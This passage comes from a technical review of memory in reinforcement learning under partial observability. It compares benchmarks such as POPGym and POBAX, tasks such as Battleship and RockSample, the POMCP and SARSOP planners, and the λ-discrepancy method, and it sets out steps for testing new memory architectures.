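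They also leave out tasks that only require an agent to memorize a random sequence. Their example is POPGym's Autoencode, in which the agent watches a shuffled deck of 52 cards and then has to repeat it backwards. The POPGym paper says only that the agent repeats the cards "in order", but POPGym's documentation specifies reverse order. The correlation horizons that Cherepanov and colleagues list also fit reverse order, since they run from 2 for the last card to 104 for the first. If the agent repeated the cards in their original order, every card would have the same horizon.

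A shuffled deck can be in 52! different orders, so remembering it exactly takes about 226 bits, more than a full Battleship board. However, the agent may have to repeat only the suits, which would take about 95 bits. Episode scores in POPGym lie between −1 and 1, and the memoryless agent scores between −0.47 and −0.49. If right and wrong answers count equally, guessing among four suits would give −0.5, while guessing among 52 cards would give about −0.96.

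Tao and colleagues object that information does not accumulate in a task like Autoencode, where the agent learns almost nothing about the next card from the last and so has nothing to work out. In Battleship, by contrast, a miss next to a hit changes where the rest of the ship is likely to be. They also write that only one of exponentially many action sequences in Autoencode earns a reward. This does not seem to hold for POPGym's version, where the GRU agent scored −0.28 on the easy level, probably because it got credit for some correct answers.

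Like Autoencode, the T-Maze tests pure recall, but Tao and colleagues include it as a sanity check. Leaving out Autoencode makes sense for a suite about inferring hidden states, but without it, no task in POBAX directly measures how much an agent can store.

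## How can one tell that a higher score comes from better memory?

A recurrent agent can outscore a memoryless one without remembering anything useful, for example because it has a larger network, better settings or an extra input. Tao and colleagues call a task memory improvable if agents that observe more of the state score higher when the learning algorithm, network size and other factors are roughly equal. The gap between the scores estimates how much an agent could gain by remembering.

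If the gap is small, either the hidden information hardly matters or something else, such as a badly chosen learning rate, is limiting both agents. In both cases, a high score on the task would be weak evidence of good memory.

### The floor and the two ceilings

A memoryless agent given the ordinary observations provides the lower baseline. The upper baseline can come from a perfect-memory agent, whose observation includes a record of the past, or from a full-state agent, which also sees information that no such record could reveal. Tao and colleagues expect a good memory agent to match the perfect-memory agent, but they treat the full-state score as an upper bound that is often unreachable.

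The choice of ceiling matters a great deal in a task with noisy observations. In the RockSample example with three checks at 75% accuracy, the rover earns 2.5 if it acts on the last reading alone, 3.44 if it follows the majority and 5 if it can see whether the rock is good. Memory can therefore close only 0.94, or 38%, of the 2.5 gap between the floor and the full-state ceiling, and the rest is due to sensor noise.

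A designer can also create a gap by hiding more of a task that is already partially observable, as in Crafter without its inventory. A memory agent may be able to match the score of an agent playing the ordinary game if its own history contains everything the designer removed.

In the POBAX results, averaged over 30 runs per agent, all three memory agents score between the floor and the ceiling. Tao and colleagues conclude that the improvement most likely comes from dealing with partial observability. This conclusion is convincing only to the extent that the other factors were equal.

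### When the agent that sees less scores higher

The clearest warning that a higher score may not come from better memory is from simulated robots. In masked MuJoCo control, the agent receives either the positions or the velocities of the robot's joints, but not both. Tao and colleagues trained a memoryless and a recurrent agent on these partial descriptions, and a second memoryless agent on the full description. They ran each agent 30 times for 50 million steps. More often than not, the recurrent agent beat the agent with the full description, which should have done best. This happened on position-only Walker and on the Ant task mentioned earlier.

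Memory alone cannot explain this. The recurrent agent can estimate the velocities from remembered positions, but that gives it at most the information the full-state agent already has. The rest of its lead must come from some other difference between the networks or their training, such as network size. At a width of 256, the memoryless network has three 256 × 256 weight matrices after its input layer, or about 197,000 weights, while the GRU in the recurrent network has six, or about 393,000.

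For the two masked tasks in POBAX, velocity-only Walker and HalfCheetah, Tao and colleagues gave the full-state agent a recurrent network because it performed better. This makes the ceiling a fairer target for the recurrent agent, but the floor and the ceiling then differ in their networks as well as their observations, as they do in RockSample.

To separate the effect of memory from a network's other advantages, it is enough to train a memoryless agent and a recurrent agent, each once with the hidden information and once without it. If the recurrent agent scores higher even when nothing is hidden, its network must have some advantage other than memory. Subtracting this difference in scores from the difference on the partially observable task gives an estimate of what memory contributes.

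The paired games in POPGym Arcade make this calculation possible. The table shows it for the LRU, using the scores that Wang and colleagues report.

| Game and level | LRU's lead over the memoryless agent, partial version | Lead, full version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, easy | 0.50 | −0.09 | 0.59 |
| Battleship, easy | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Battleship, medium | 0.53 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
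| NoisyPole, hard | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.04 |

On easy Battleship, the LRU has no lead when the whole board is visible, so memory probably explains its lead on the partial version. On the medium level, about a third of the lead remains when nothing is hidden. In NoisyPole, where the agent balances a pole despite random disturbances, almost all of it remains. Memory may still be useful there, because the noise could leave something to infer even in the full version. Subtracting the lead on the full version from the lead on the partial version also assumes that the effects of memory and of the LRU's other advantages add up, which is doubtful when scores are close to their maximum of 1.

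Other tasks hide most of the state but still require little memory. On POPGym's hardest maze-exploration task, the memoryless agent scored 0.858 and the LSTM −0.206. Morad and colleagues also tested a memoryless agent that is given the current step number. It nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task with hidden positions. The step number does not reveal where the pole is, but changing behavior on a fixed schedule was apparently enough. Morad and colleagues recommend this agent as a standard baseline, and its score is a useful second minimum for memory agents to beat.

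### How training settings change the result

Tao and colleagues also measured the effect of two general settings, with five runs each. The first was the number of copies of the task that run in parallel. On the first DeepMind Lab grid maze, agents generally performed better when trained with 256 copies than with 64, for the same total number of steps.

The number of environment copies changes how an agent uses the same total experience. With POBAX's default of 128 steps per copy in each round of PPO, 64 copies produce 8,192 steps per round, so a run of 10 million steps has about 1,220 rounds. With 256 copies, each round has 32,768 steps and the run has only about 305 rounds. The agent then updates its network less often, but each update is more stable because it averages over more varied experience. If one study uses 64 copies and another uses 256, their scores are not comparable even when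 both report 10 million steps.

The second setting was network width. On velocity-only Walker, widening the network from 32 to 64 and then to 256 improved scores both times, though the second gain was smaller. In POBAX, the width also sets the size of the GRU's hidden state. A wider recurrent agent therefore has both more memory capacity and more computing power, and one cannot tell from its higher score which of the two helped.

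In their main experiments, Tao and colleagues use the same general settings for every agent on a task and tune only the learning algorithm's settings. They choose the combination with the largest area under the learning curve, which favors fast learning, and then retrain the agent with 30 seeds. On the T-Maze, they try 24 combinations for most agents but 54 for Allen and colleagues' method, which adds a training objective to recurrent PPO. The larger search gives this method a better chance of getting good settings.

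The way an agent collects experience also affects its score. In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small change to the policy that gathers training data altered scores under partial observability by about 10%. Exploration bonuses could have a similar effect. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks kept the training signal fixed, so they could not show whether such a bonus changes the gaps between memory architectures.

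Some studies outside this line of benchmarks control the comparison more tightly. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026), a paper on planning, gives every method the same planner and the same amount of memory, so that only the content of the memory differs. The paper's own method led by the most on three tasks where the current observation reveals little about the agent's location. This pattern is evidence that the leads come from better memory, since there is no particular reason to expect a better network or planner to help most on those tasks. In robotics, *Remember what you did?* (2026) keeps the physics identical across versions of a pushing task and changes only what the robot cannot see. Its agents with and without memory generate movements with the same kind of network component.

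### Does memory help in Battleship?

POPGym and POBAX seem to disagree on whether memory improves scores in Battleship. On the easy level of POPGym's version, the memoryless agent scored −0.325 and the GRU agent −0.320, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The best score, −0.226, came from a memoryless agent given the step number. In POBAX, all three memory agents outscore the memoryless one.

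Tao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to small differences in tuning and testing methods, and note that many earlier studies did not tune their settings at all. Morad and colleagues had earlier found that all 13 of their networks ended with nearly the same score, which they thought could be due to the training algorithm, PPO, rather than to the memory models.

The two versions of Battleship differ in more than their settings, however:

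| | POPGym | POBAX |
|---|---|---|
| Firing at the same cell again | Allowed, with a penalty | Impossible |
| Reward for a miss | 0 | −1, as for any other shot |
| Observation | Position and result of the last shot | Position and result of the last shot |
| Training steps | 15 million | 10 million |
| Runs per result | 3 | 30 |
| Combinations of settings tried on Battleship | 1 | 24 for most agents |
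| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.0025 for the memoryless and recurrent agents |
| λ | 1 | 0.1 for the memoryless agent, 0.7 for the recurrent one |
| Bonus for varied actions | None | 0.05 |
| Size of the recurrent state | 256 | 512 |

The setting λ controls the mix of the two kinds of value estimate described for the T-Maze. At λ = 0, the agent counts one reward and then uses its own estimate of the rest, and at λ = 1 it counts all the rewards that follow.

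POPGym's agents trained for longer, so the amount of training cannot explain the disagreement, but tuning could. Morad and colleagues chose their settings by trial and error on two much simpler tasks, Repeat First and Repeat Previous, and then made them more conservative. The learning rate that worked best for POBAX's recurrent agent was 50 times higher than theirs.

POPGym's scores also suggest that training went wrong. Under POPGym's rules, any agent that never repeats a shot scores at least 0, but all 13 networks scored below 0 on all three levels. An agent can avoid repeats without memory because it sees where its last shot landed and can always fire at the next cell in reading order until it has covered the board. The memoryless agent therefore scored far below what is possible without memory, and the agents with memory failed to learn this simple strategy too. These scores are very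 weak evidence of how much memory could help in Battleship.

This supports the view that training was at fault, but it does not show that better settings alone would have fixed the problem. POBAX's action mask prevents the mistake that lost POPGym's agents so many points. POPGym's agents might have shown a benefit from memory with their original settings if they had used such a mask, and POBAX's agents might not have shown one without it. Neither paper reports testing this.

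Battleship in POPGym Arcade, which shares an author with the original POPGym, has no mask either, yet the LRU scored far higher than the memoryless agent on every partially observable version. Memory can therefore help without a mask, although this game also differs from the original by using a cursor, images and another learning algorithm. The transformer, however, scored below the memoryless agent, so a study that tested only that memory network would have found no benefit from memory.

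Tao and colleagues are probably right that POPGym's result reflects how the agents trained more than the game. To find out how much of the result is due to settings, a researcher could remove the mask from POBAX and tune the agents again, or run the POBAX search on POPGym's version.

### When the gap is misleading

The gap depends on how well each agent learns, so it can overstate or understate what memory could add. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, measured this in a control task small enough to solve exactly. The agent has to keep a number close to zero without using much effort, while a second, hidden number keeps changing the first.

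The best possible controller, which uses the whole history, has a cost of 0.1989. The best linear rule based on the current observation alone has a cost of 0.2196, which is 10.4% higher. For an agent that already follows this rule, memory can lower the cost by at most 0.0207.

Gözel then trained PPO agents for 10 million steps, with five runs per setting. Some agents saw only the current observation, and others saw the last 32. The table shows their median costs (lower is better) for two values of λ.

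| Agent | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.3175 | 0.2338 |
| Last 32 observations | 0.3165 | 0.2265 |
| Best linear rule without memory | 0.2196 | 0.2196 |
| Best controller with memory | 0.1989 | 0.1989 |

At λ = 0.9, the trained memoryless agent's cost is 0.119 higher than the best controller's, which makes the task look highly memory improvable. At λ = 0.99, the gap is only 0.035, although the task is the same. Only about a sixth of the gap at λ = 0.9 comes from the limits of a linear rule without memory, and the rest arises because the agent does not find the best rule available to it. Giving the agent 32 observations made almost no difference at λ = 0.9, even though they contain the information needed to estimate the hidden number.

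The cause is an error in the agent's value estimates. The hidden number keeps the visible one away from zero for long periods, but the estimates are based only on the visible number. The agent therefore greatly overestimates the future penalties from a deviation and learns to correct deviations too forcefully. A larger λ reduces the error because the agent relies more on actual penalties.

This is a single small task, and Gözel did not test recurrent agents. Past observations did help in an earlier program with shorter training. In the mathematical model, the error also disappears when the value estimates use the full state, so a memory that recovered the hidden number might remove it too. Still, the experiment shows why the memoryless baseline needs as much tuning as the memory agent.

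POBAX tunes λ for its memoryless agents, but only up to 0.95. In Gözel's calculation, the excess cost is still close to its maximum at 0.95 and falls sharply between 0.98 and 0.99. The best value depends on how long the hidden influence lasts, so this calculation does not show that POBAX's memoryless scores are too low. It is a reason to try higher values before attributing a large gap to missing memory.

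Extra information can also make a task easier to learn. In a maze, an agent that sees the goal on a map can head for it and soon collects rewards to learn from, while an agent without the map first has to find the goal by chance. After limited training, part of the gap between their scores may come from exploration. If the gap shrinks when both train for longer, learning speed was probably part of the reason.

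The opposite can happen too, as the LRU's negative gap on medium Battleship shows. A small or negative gap therefore does not prove that a task needs no memory.

The meaning of "all other factors equal" is also unclear when two networks work differently. Morad and colleagues let every memory store 256 numbers. In several tasks, Tao and colleagues gave their transformer as many parameters as the recurrent agent. Wang and colleagues matched the size of the recurrent state and acknowledge that they could just as well have matched parameters or training time, which might have changed the ranking.

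The size of the memory network affects both quantities that Wang and colleagues calculate. They varied the number of layers and the size of the recurrent state on Battleship and MineSweeper, with three runs per setting. Larger networks tended to lose less when information was hidden, but to score lower when everything was visible. If two architectures are compared at only one size, the choice of size can therefore determine which one does better.

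### How to check a new memory architecture

The steps below begin with tests that need little compute and whose failures are easy to interpret. At every step, all agents should have the same number of training steps and an equally large search for settings, including λ. The final runs should use new random seeds, and there should be enough of them to estimate the average score precisely. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the average with three runs, 1.2 with five and 0.4 with 30.

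1. Train the new architecture on a T-Maze with a corridor of length 10, keeping the sign visible throughout. As with the full-state agent, falling short of the best return points to exploration, the settings or the code. With a new architecture, the memory network could also be getting in the way of learning.

2. Hide the sign after the first square. If the agent now only guesses, the likely cause is storage or credit assignment. To find out which, train the same network on recorded walks to name the sign at the junction. If it learns to do so, storage is not the problem. An agent that passes this step can carry one bit for 11 steps, though a short window of past observations would be enough for that.

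3. Make the corridor longer than any window the agent has, vary its length, and then add new signs as in the Endless T-Maze. If the agent fails only in long corridors, its memory may fade or training may not reach back far enough. If it fails only when new signs appear, it probably has trouble replacing old information. Success rules out a fixed window, and makes a single fixed rate of forgetting an unlikely explanation.

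4. Check that the trained agent uses its memory. Erase its internal state halfway down the corridor, after which its turns should be no better than guesses. If they are still correct, the observations must be revealing the answer in some other way. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (2025) offers a second check, which measures how far back the inputs that influence an agent's output lie. Its test tasks include one where the agent must repeat the observation from exactly 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps ago, so the correct distance is known. An influence from old inputs does not prove that they are useful, since value smearing produces it too.

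5. Move on to RockSample with 11 rocks, which takes 5 million steps in POBAX. Train the architecture once with the ordinary observations and once with the current probability that each rock is good. Both agents still have to check rocks, so the ordinary agent can in principle match the better-informed one. If it scores lower, it probably has trouble combining or storing its readings. If both do badly, look at exploration and route planning first.

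6. Train the architecture on Battleship for 10 million steps, with and without a grid of all past hits and misses, using the same action mask. A gap between the two agents points to memory, and scores far below Berry's strategy for both point to inference or training. Then repeat the test without the mask to see whether the agent can also keep track of where it has fired.

7. Finish with a game that has a full and a partial version, such as Navigator in POPGym Arcade, and train the new architecture and a memoryless agent on both. If the new agent fails even when everything is visible, it cannot interpret the images or plan a route, and its score on the partial version says little about memory. If it succeeds, compare its lead over the memoryless agent in the two versions. Only the part of the lead that disappears when nothing is hidden counts as evidence of better memory.

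## How do learning agents compare with planners and with one another?

A planner starts with a model or simulator of the task, while a learning agent has only experience, and this can make a large difference on RockSample. *Neural Value Iteration* (You, Çakır and colleagues, 2025) tested both on RockSample[11, 11]. The planner SARSOP averaged a return of 19.09, while a recurrent PPO agent averaged 6.30, which is what a rover gets by driving straight to the exit. The agent never learned to look for good rocks, so it had nothing to remember. Learning agents also rank differently on different tasks.

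### How POMCP plans

Silver and Veness's POMCP (partially observable Monte-Carlo planning) plans with a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and returns the next state, an observation and a reward. It does not need formulas for the transition and observation probabilities. POMCP represents its belief as a collection of sampled states, called particles. In RockSample, each particle is one guess about which rocks are good. If a rock is good in 60% of the particles, POMCP treats it as 60% likely to be good.

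Before each move, POMCP builds a search tree in which every node stands for a possible history. A node stores how many simulations have passed through it and their average return from that point. Each simulation has five steps:

1. Draw a state at random from the particles and treat it as the true state.
2. Choose an action a. If the tree already covers the current history h, take the action with the highest V(ha) + c√(ln N(h) / N(ha)). V is the average return, N is the number of visits, and ha is the history h followed by a.
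3. Pass the state and the action to the simulator, and move to the node for the resulting observation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the simulation reaches a history that isn't in the tree. Add one node for it, and play on with a simple rule, such as random moves.
5. Add up the discounted rewards, and update the averages along the path.

The second term in step 2 is a bonus for actions that POMCP has rarely tried. Suppose c = 10 and POMCP has run 100 simulations through a node. It tried one action 80 times, for an average return of 12, and another 20 times, for an average of 10. The bonuses are 2.4 and 4.8, so the totals are 14.4 and 14.8, and POMCP tries the second action in the next simulation. As that action's count rises, its bonus shrinks, and POMCP returns to the first action unless the second proves better.

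When its time runs out, POMCP takes the action with the highest average return, ignoring the exploration bonus. The node that matches this action and the real observation becomes the root of the next search, and POMCP discards the rest of the tree. The simulated states that reached this node become particles for the new belief.

Keeping only the sampled states, or particles, whose simulated reading matches the real one has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Suppose a rock is good in 500 of 1,000 particles and the rover checks it from a distance where the sensor is 75% accurate. The simulator returns "good" for about 375 of the particles with a good rock and 125 of those with a bad one. If the real reading is "good", only these roughly 500 particles are kept, and the rock is good in about 75% of them.

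The example also shows a weakness, because one reading eliminates half of the particles. POMCP can draw more, but after dozens of shots in Battleship, hardly any randomly drawn layout matches all the results. Silver and Veness therefore added altered copies of existing particles. They swapped two ships of different lengths, put two short ships in place of a long one, or moved up to four ships, and kept the new layout if it was legal.

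They also proved that the search converges to the optimal values as the number of simulations grows, if the belief is correct. With a limited number of particles, the belief is only approximate.

### SARSOP and the planners' scores

*SARSOP* (Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, 2008) introduced a planner that computes its policy before the task begins. It stores the policy as a set of α-vectors, each listing the expected return of one plan from every possible state. If we consider only the rock a rover is standing on, the plan "sample" has the vector (10, −10) for a good and a bad rock, and the plan "skip" has (0, 0). If the rock is good with probability p, sampling has an expected return of 20p − 10 and skipping has 0, so the rover should sample when p is above 0.5.

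Like HSVI, SARSOP keeps upper and lower bounds on the best return and follows simulated paths to beliefs where the gap between the bounds matters. It also tries to consider only beliefs that an optimal policy could reach. If the upper bound for one action is below the lower bound for another, an optimal policy would never take the first action, so SARSOP discards the beliefs that follow from it.

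The table shows the discounted returns that Silver and Veness list for RockSample. AEMS2 and HSVI-BFS are planners that search during the task but start from bounds computed in advance. "Rollouts" is POMCP without the search tree.

| Planner | RockSample[7, 8] | RockSample[11, 11] | RockSample[15, 15] |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEMS2 | 21.37 | – | – |
| HSVI-BFS | 21.46 | – | – |
| SARSOP | 21.39 | 21.56 | – |
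| POMCP | 20.71 | 20.01 | 15.32 |
| Rollouts | 9.46 | 8.70 | 7.56 |

POMCP reaches 97% of SARSOP's score on the smallest task and 93% on the middle one. It had one second to plan each move, while SARSOP had about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance. With four seconds per move, POMCP matched SARSOP on the middle task. The full-width planners in the first three rows could not run on the largest task, so it is unclear how much of POMCP's drop to 15.32 there comes from the planner and how much from the longer distances.

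POMCP's search tree more than doubles the score at every size of RockSample, whereas it hardly helps in Battleship. Checking a rock is worthwhile only if the rover's later moves depend on the reading, and the tree lets POMCP plan different moves for different readings.

POMCP's scores also depend on prior knowledge, because POMCP used the rule about counting "good" and "bad" readings. The scores of other planners that search during the task depend on prior knowledge too. In the survey by Ross and colleagues, a planner called BI-POMDP scored 18.43 on RockSample[7, 8] when its lower bound came from policies that always repeat one action. With a better bound, computed in advance by another planner, it scored 21.36.

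The time a planner needs can depend on details of the task. Kurniawati and colleagues report that SARSOP took 400 seconds to reach 21.27 on RockSample[7, 8], while HSVI2, the 2005 version of HSVI, took 250. HSVI2 calculated only selected entries of its vectors, which works well when the rover's position is certain. Without this shortcut, it reached only 18.98 after 400 seconds.

### A recurrent agent that drove to the exit

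You et al. compared recurrent PPO with four planners that compute a policy in advance. Their planner, Neural Value Iteration (NVI), replaces each α-vector with a small neural network that estimates the vector's entries. On RockSample[20, 20], a single α-vector would have more than 419 million entries, while one of their example networks takes up less than 20 megabytes.

The table compares each result with the return for driving straight to the exit, which is 10 · 0.95^(n−2) on an n × n grid. This assumes that the exit reward comes on move n − 1, which fits the reported scores.

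| Task | Recurrent PPO | Driving straight out | Best planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| RockSample[7, 8] | 7.73 | 7.74 | 21.57 (SARSOP) |
| RockSample[11, 11] | 6.30 | 6.30 | 19.09 (SARSOP) |
| RockSample[15, 15] | 6.16 | 5.13 | 13.60 (NVI) |
| RockSample[20, 20] | 3.97 | 3.97 | 12.31 (NVI) |

PPO's scores almost exactly match those of the simple strategy on three of the four tasks. On RockSample[15, 15], its average score is higher and scores vary widely between runs, so at least one run must have learned more than the simple strategy. You and colleagues report that the agents often settled on going directly to the exit, although some training episodes looked promising.

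An agent that samples unchecked rocks gains nothing on average, and each extra step makes the exit reward worth 5% less, so the first improvement it finds is to leave quickly. Training gets stuck there because an agent that leaves quickly rarely checks a rock and then acts on the reading, which gives it little evidence that checking increases its reward.

You et al. tuned the agent with 50 trials per task, but their search may have missed good values for the most important setting, the weight of PPO's optional bonus for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring. They tried weights from 0 to 0.1 and chose 0.015 for RockSample[11, 11]. Tao et al. used 0.2 on the same task, and Allen et al. used 0.35 because it requires more exploration. You et al. acknowledge that Tao et al. report higher scores on RockSample and suggest that different settings or versions of the task could explain this.

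The gap is much smaller on some other tasks. In Light Dark, an agent on a line has to find its position, but its observations are accurate only in one lit area. Recurrent PPO scored 3.26, compared with 2.94 for one planner and 3.74 for the best. In Lidar Roomba, where a cleaning robot has to find its position with a noisy distance sensor, PPO scored −2.07 and NVI 2.03.

### What a planner knows

SARSOP needs the most information. The released program, AdaCompNUS's *SARSOP*, takes a file containing a model of the task and outputs a policy file. For RockSample, the model includes the rocks' positions, how the sensor's accuracy falls with distance, and the reward for each action. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025), which introduced another planner in the comparison, describes SARSOP as the usual point of comparison for small and medium-sized tasks. It also notes that the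 other planners it tested do not need an explicit model.

POMCP needs only a simulator, but that gives it a great advantage over agents that learn from ordinary experience. It can start the simulator from any state and replay the same situation thousands of times before making a real move. A learning agent cannot go back to try another action, and it never sees which state it was in.

The planners also do not have to learn a memory function, because SARSOP uses Bayes' rule to combine readings of the same rock and POMCP uses particles to do the same.

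A planner's score is still a useful target for a learning agent, provided the planner runs on the same map with the same rules. Unlike a full-state agent, a planner has to use steps to check rocks, so its score shows what is possible without seeing the hidden state. In POBAX, the rock positions stay the same throughout a training run, so a learning agent could in principle discover everything in the planner's model.

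### Why scores from different papers may not be comparable

SARSOP scored 21.56 on RockSample[11, 11] in Silver and Veness's table, with a margin of ±0.11, and 19.09 in You and colleagues'. The newer score is an average over five runs, each with different rock positions, and the rover always started far from the exit. Its spread of ±2.40 suggests that the map matters a great deal, so the lower score is not evidence that SARSOP got worse.

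The discount factor can have a much larger effect. Suppose a rover samples a good rock on every tenth move through move 50 and leaves on move 60. Its return is 15.0 with γ = 0.95, as in the planning papers, 43.3 with γ = 0.99, as in Allen and colleagues' version, and 60 without discounting. Allen and colleagues plot undiscounted returns in their main results and discounted ones in an appendix, so a learning agent that scores 30 in their main figure has not necessarily beaten a planner with a discounted score of 21.

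Even within You and colleagues' comparison, the scores come from different implementations of RockSample. Their PPO agents trained on the POBAX version, where a "bad" reading looks the same as no reading, while the planners received separate observations for the two. This probably had little effect on an agent that didn't check rocks, but it would matter for a better agent that did.

Computing time is also hard to compare. Silver and Veness report that SARSOP took about 1,000 seconds with a model that describes the rover's position and the rocks separately. In experiments by You and colleagues, just loading the 11 × 11 task took about 14 gigabytes of memory and more than 24 hours, and the loading time did not count toward SARSOP's six-hour limit.

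Battleship scores are easier to compare because the planning and learning studies use the same rewards. POMCP's return is above 56 with four ships. However, Tao and colleagues plot their agents' learning curves without listing final scores, and their version of the game allows ships to touch.

The planners' and learning agents' versions of Pac-Man have different rewards. In the planners' version, Silver and Veness report that POMCP achieved an average undiscounted return of over 300 with some advice about which directions to prefer, and 260 without it. Rollouts alone scored 230 with the advice and 130 without it.

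### The λ-discrepancy

Recurrent PPO improves its memory only through the rewards that follow. Allen and colleagues added a second training signal, the λ-discrepancy, which is the difference between a value estimate based on complete episodes and one based on the next reward and observation. The two estimates agree if the current observation contains everything relevant about the past, and usually differ if it doesn't.

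The λ in the name is the setting that mixes these two kinds of estimate in PPO. More precisely, the mixture averages over estimates that count n rewards and then use the estimated value of the observation reached, with weights (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹. The λ-discrepancy for two settings λ₁ and λ₂ is

Λ = ‖Q^(λ₁) − Q^(λ₂)‖

where Q gives the estimated value of each action after each observation. The double bars stand for a weighted measure of the overall size of the difference, such as the root mean square.

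The table gives both estimates for the earlier example of a memoryless T-Maze agent that always turns north, without discounting.

| Observation | Complete episodes (λ = 1) | One step (λ = 0) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign pointing north | 4 | 1.95 | 2.05 |
| Sign pointing south | −0.1 | 1.95 | −2.05 |
| Corridor | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |
| Junction | 1.95 | 1.95 | 0 |

The estimates differ at the signs because the corridor and the junction look the same whichever sign the agent saw. If the agent remembers the sign, every step has a value of 4 after a north sign and −0.1 after a south sign, regardless of the estimation method. Reducing the difference between the estimates therefore teaches the agent to remember the sign even while it still always turns north. Once it remembers the sign, it can learn to turn correctly.

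This signal depends on the policy. If the agent turns north with probability p, the difference at the north sign is 2.05(2p − 1), which is zero when p = 0.5. An agent that has just started training may have p close to 0.5 and get almost no signal. But Allen and colleagues proved that if any policy produces a λ-discrepancy in a given task, almost all policies do. In their experiments on small tasks, they drew 100 random policies and trained the memory with the one that had the largest discrepancy.

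In a few tasks, no memoryless policy produces a discrepancy. Allen and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees two colors in a row and must choose one action if they match and another if they don't. Neither color alone affects the expected reward, so every value estimate is zero. Giving the agent one bit of memory with random update rules almost always revealed a discrepancy.

The choice of λ also matters. In a T-Maze with a corridor of length 5, the value estimate for the north sign is 1.95 + 2.05λ⁶, which gives 1.95 at λ = 0.1, 1.98 at λ = 0.5 and 3.46 at λ = 0.95. Comparing the estimates at 0.1 and 0.95 would reveal the missing information much more clearly than comparing those at 0.1 and 0.5, which are almost equal.

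### Results on Battleship, Pac-Man and RockSample

For larger tasks, Allen and colleagues used a recurrent PPO agent with two critics, which estimate values with different settings of λ. Training reduces each critic's error and the squared difference between their estimates. The second critic increases the number of parameters by about 12%.

They tested this agent on Battleship, Pac-Man and two sizes of RockSample, with 30 runs per task. On all four, it learned faster and finished with higher scores than ordinary recurrent PPO and memoryless PPO. The difference was clearest on RockSample[15, 15], where the two other agents, like those of You and colleagues, soon learned to leave for the exit reward of 10 and never improved.

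Allen and colleagues also tested what the Pac-Man agents remembered by training a separate network to reconstruct, from an agent's hidden state, which pieces of food were still in the maze. Reconstructions from the agent trained with the λ-discrepancy showed more accurately where it had already been. On small tasks such as the T-Maze and the Tiger problem, the λ-discrepancy made no difference, because ordinary recurrent PPO was already close to optimal.

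The comparison on the large tasks was somewhat uneven. The hyperparameter values that Allen and colleagues list allow 20 combinations of learning rate and λ for ordinary PPO, and 400 combinations for their own method, which has two more hyperparameters. They reran the chosen combinations with new seeds, which removes the luck of a single good run, but a larger search is still more likely to find a good combination.

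One search result does support their explanation. The 400 combinations included agents with two critics but no penalty for the difference between them, and none of these was the best option on any task.

### The POBAX comparison, task by task

Tao and colleagues compared ordinary recurrent PPO, recurrent PPO with the λ-discrepancy, and Transformer-XL trained with PPO. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Transformer-XL can look back over a long window with a fixed amount of computation per step because it stores its internal results from earlier steps.

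All three agents scored between the memoryless agent and the upper reference on all 11 tasks, but Tao and colleagues do not rank them or list their final scores. They do list the settings that worked best for each agent on each task:

| Task | λ, recurrent PPO | λ, Transformer-XL | λ₁ and λ₂, λ-discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, length 10 | 0.7 | 0.9 | **0.95 and 0.95** |
| RockSample[11, 11] | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.95 |
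| RockSample[15, 15] | 0.95 | 0.3 | **0.5 and 0.5** |
| Battleship | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah, velocities only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.7 |
| Walker, velocities only | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95 and 0.95** |
| First DeepMind Lab grid maze | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 and 0.5 |
| Second DeepMind Lab grid maze | 0.95 | 0.95 | **0.95 and 0.95** |
| Ant from images | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah from images | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.95 and 0.95** |
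| Crafter without inventory | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 and 0.95 |

In the five tasks with bold entries, the two values of λ are the same, so both critics estimate the same quantity. The difference between them should therefore disappear whether or not the agent remembers anything useful, so unlike in the T-Maze example, it cannot show that memory is missing. Any advantage over ordinary recurrent PPO on these tasks must have another cause. For example, training two critics to match each other may give steadier estimates than using one.

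One of these tasks is RockSample[15, 15], where the method had its clearest success in 2024. Allen and colleagues used λ values of 0.1 and 0.5 there. The POBAX search also included different λ values but selected 0.5 for both, so the resulting agent has the method's name but doesn't use its main idea. This doesn't disprove the earlier result, because the number of parallel copies, the network size and the exploration bonus also changed.

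The other columns show how much a ranking could depend on the settings. In Battleship and RockSample[11, 11], Transformer-XL did best with λ = 0.1, while the recurrent agent did best with 0.7 and 0.95, respectively. A comparison that used the same λ for all agents might have favored the recurrent agent at 0.95 and the transformer at 0.1.

The networks differ in more than their memory. In Battleship, Tao and colleagues gave the recurrent network an extra layer that processes the result of the last shot, but they describe no such layer for the transformer. If the recurrent agent does better there, this could be partly because it receives the most important input in a more convenient form.

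### Does any ranking hold across tasks?

The largest early ranking came from POPGym in 2023, when Morad and colleagues compared 13 networks with the same PPO settings. The GRU had the best average score, but results differed greatly between tasks. For example, the memoryless agent outscored the LSTM on the hardest maze-exploration task. A network's average therefore also depends on how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

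No memory architecture leads in all of the later comparisons. Transformers beat LSTMs on the passive T-Maze, but the LSTM beat a transformer on the Endless T-Maze. In POPGym Arcade, the LRU had the best overall score, and the transformer did worse than a memoryless agent on Battleship.

Some of these reversals fit what the tasks require, such as remembering a sign for hundreds of steps or replacing it with a new one. Others probably come from training, as GTrXL's improvement from the Endless T-Maze to the Rune T-Maze suggests.

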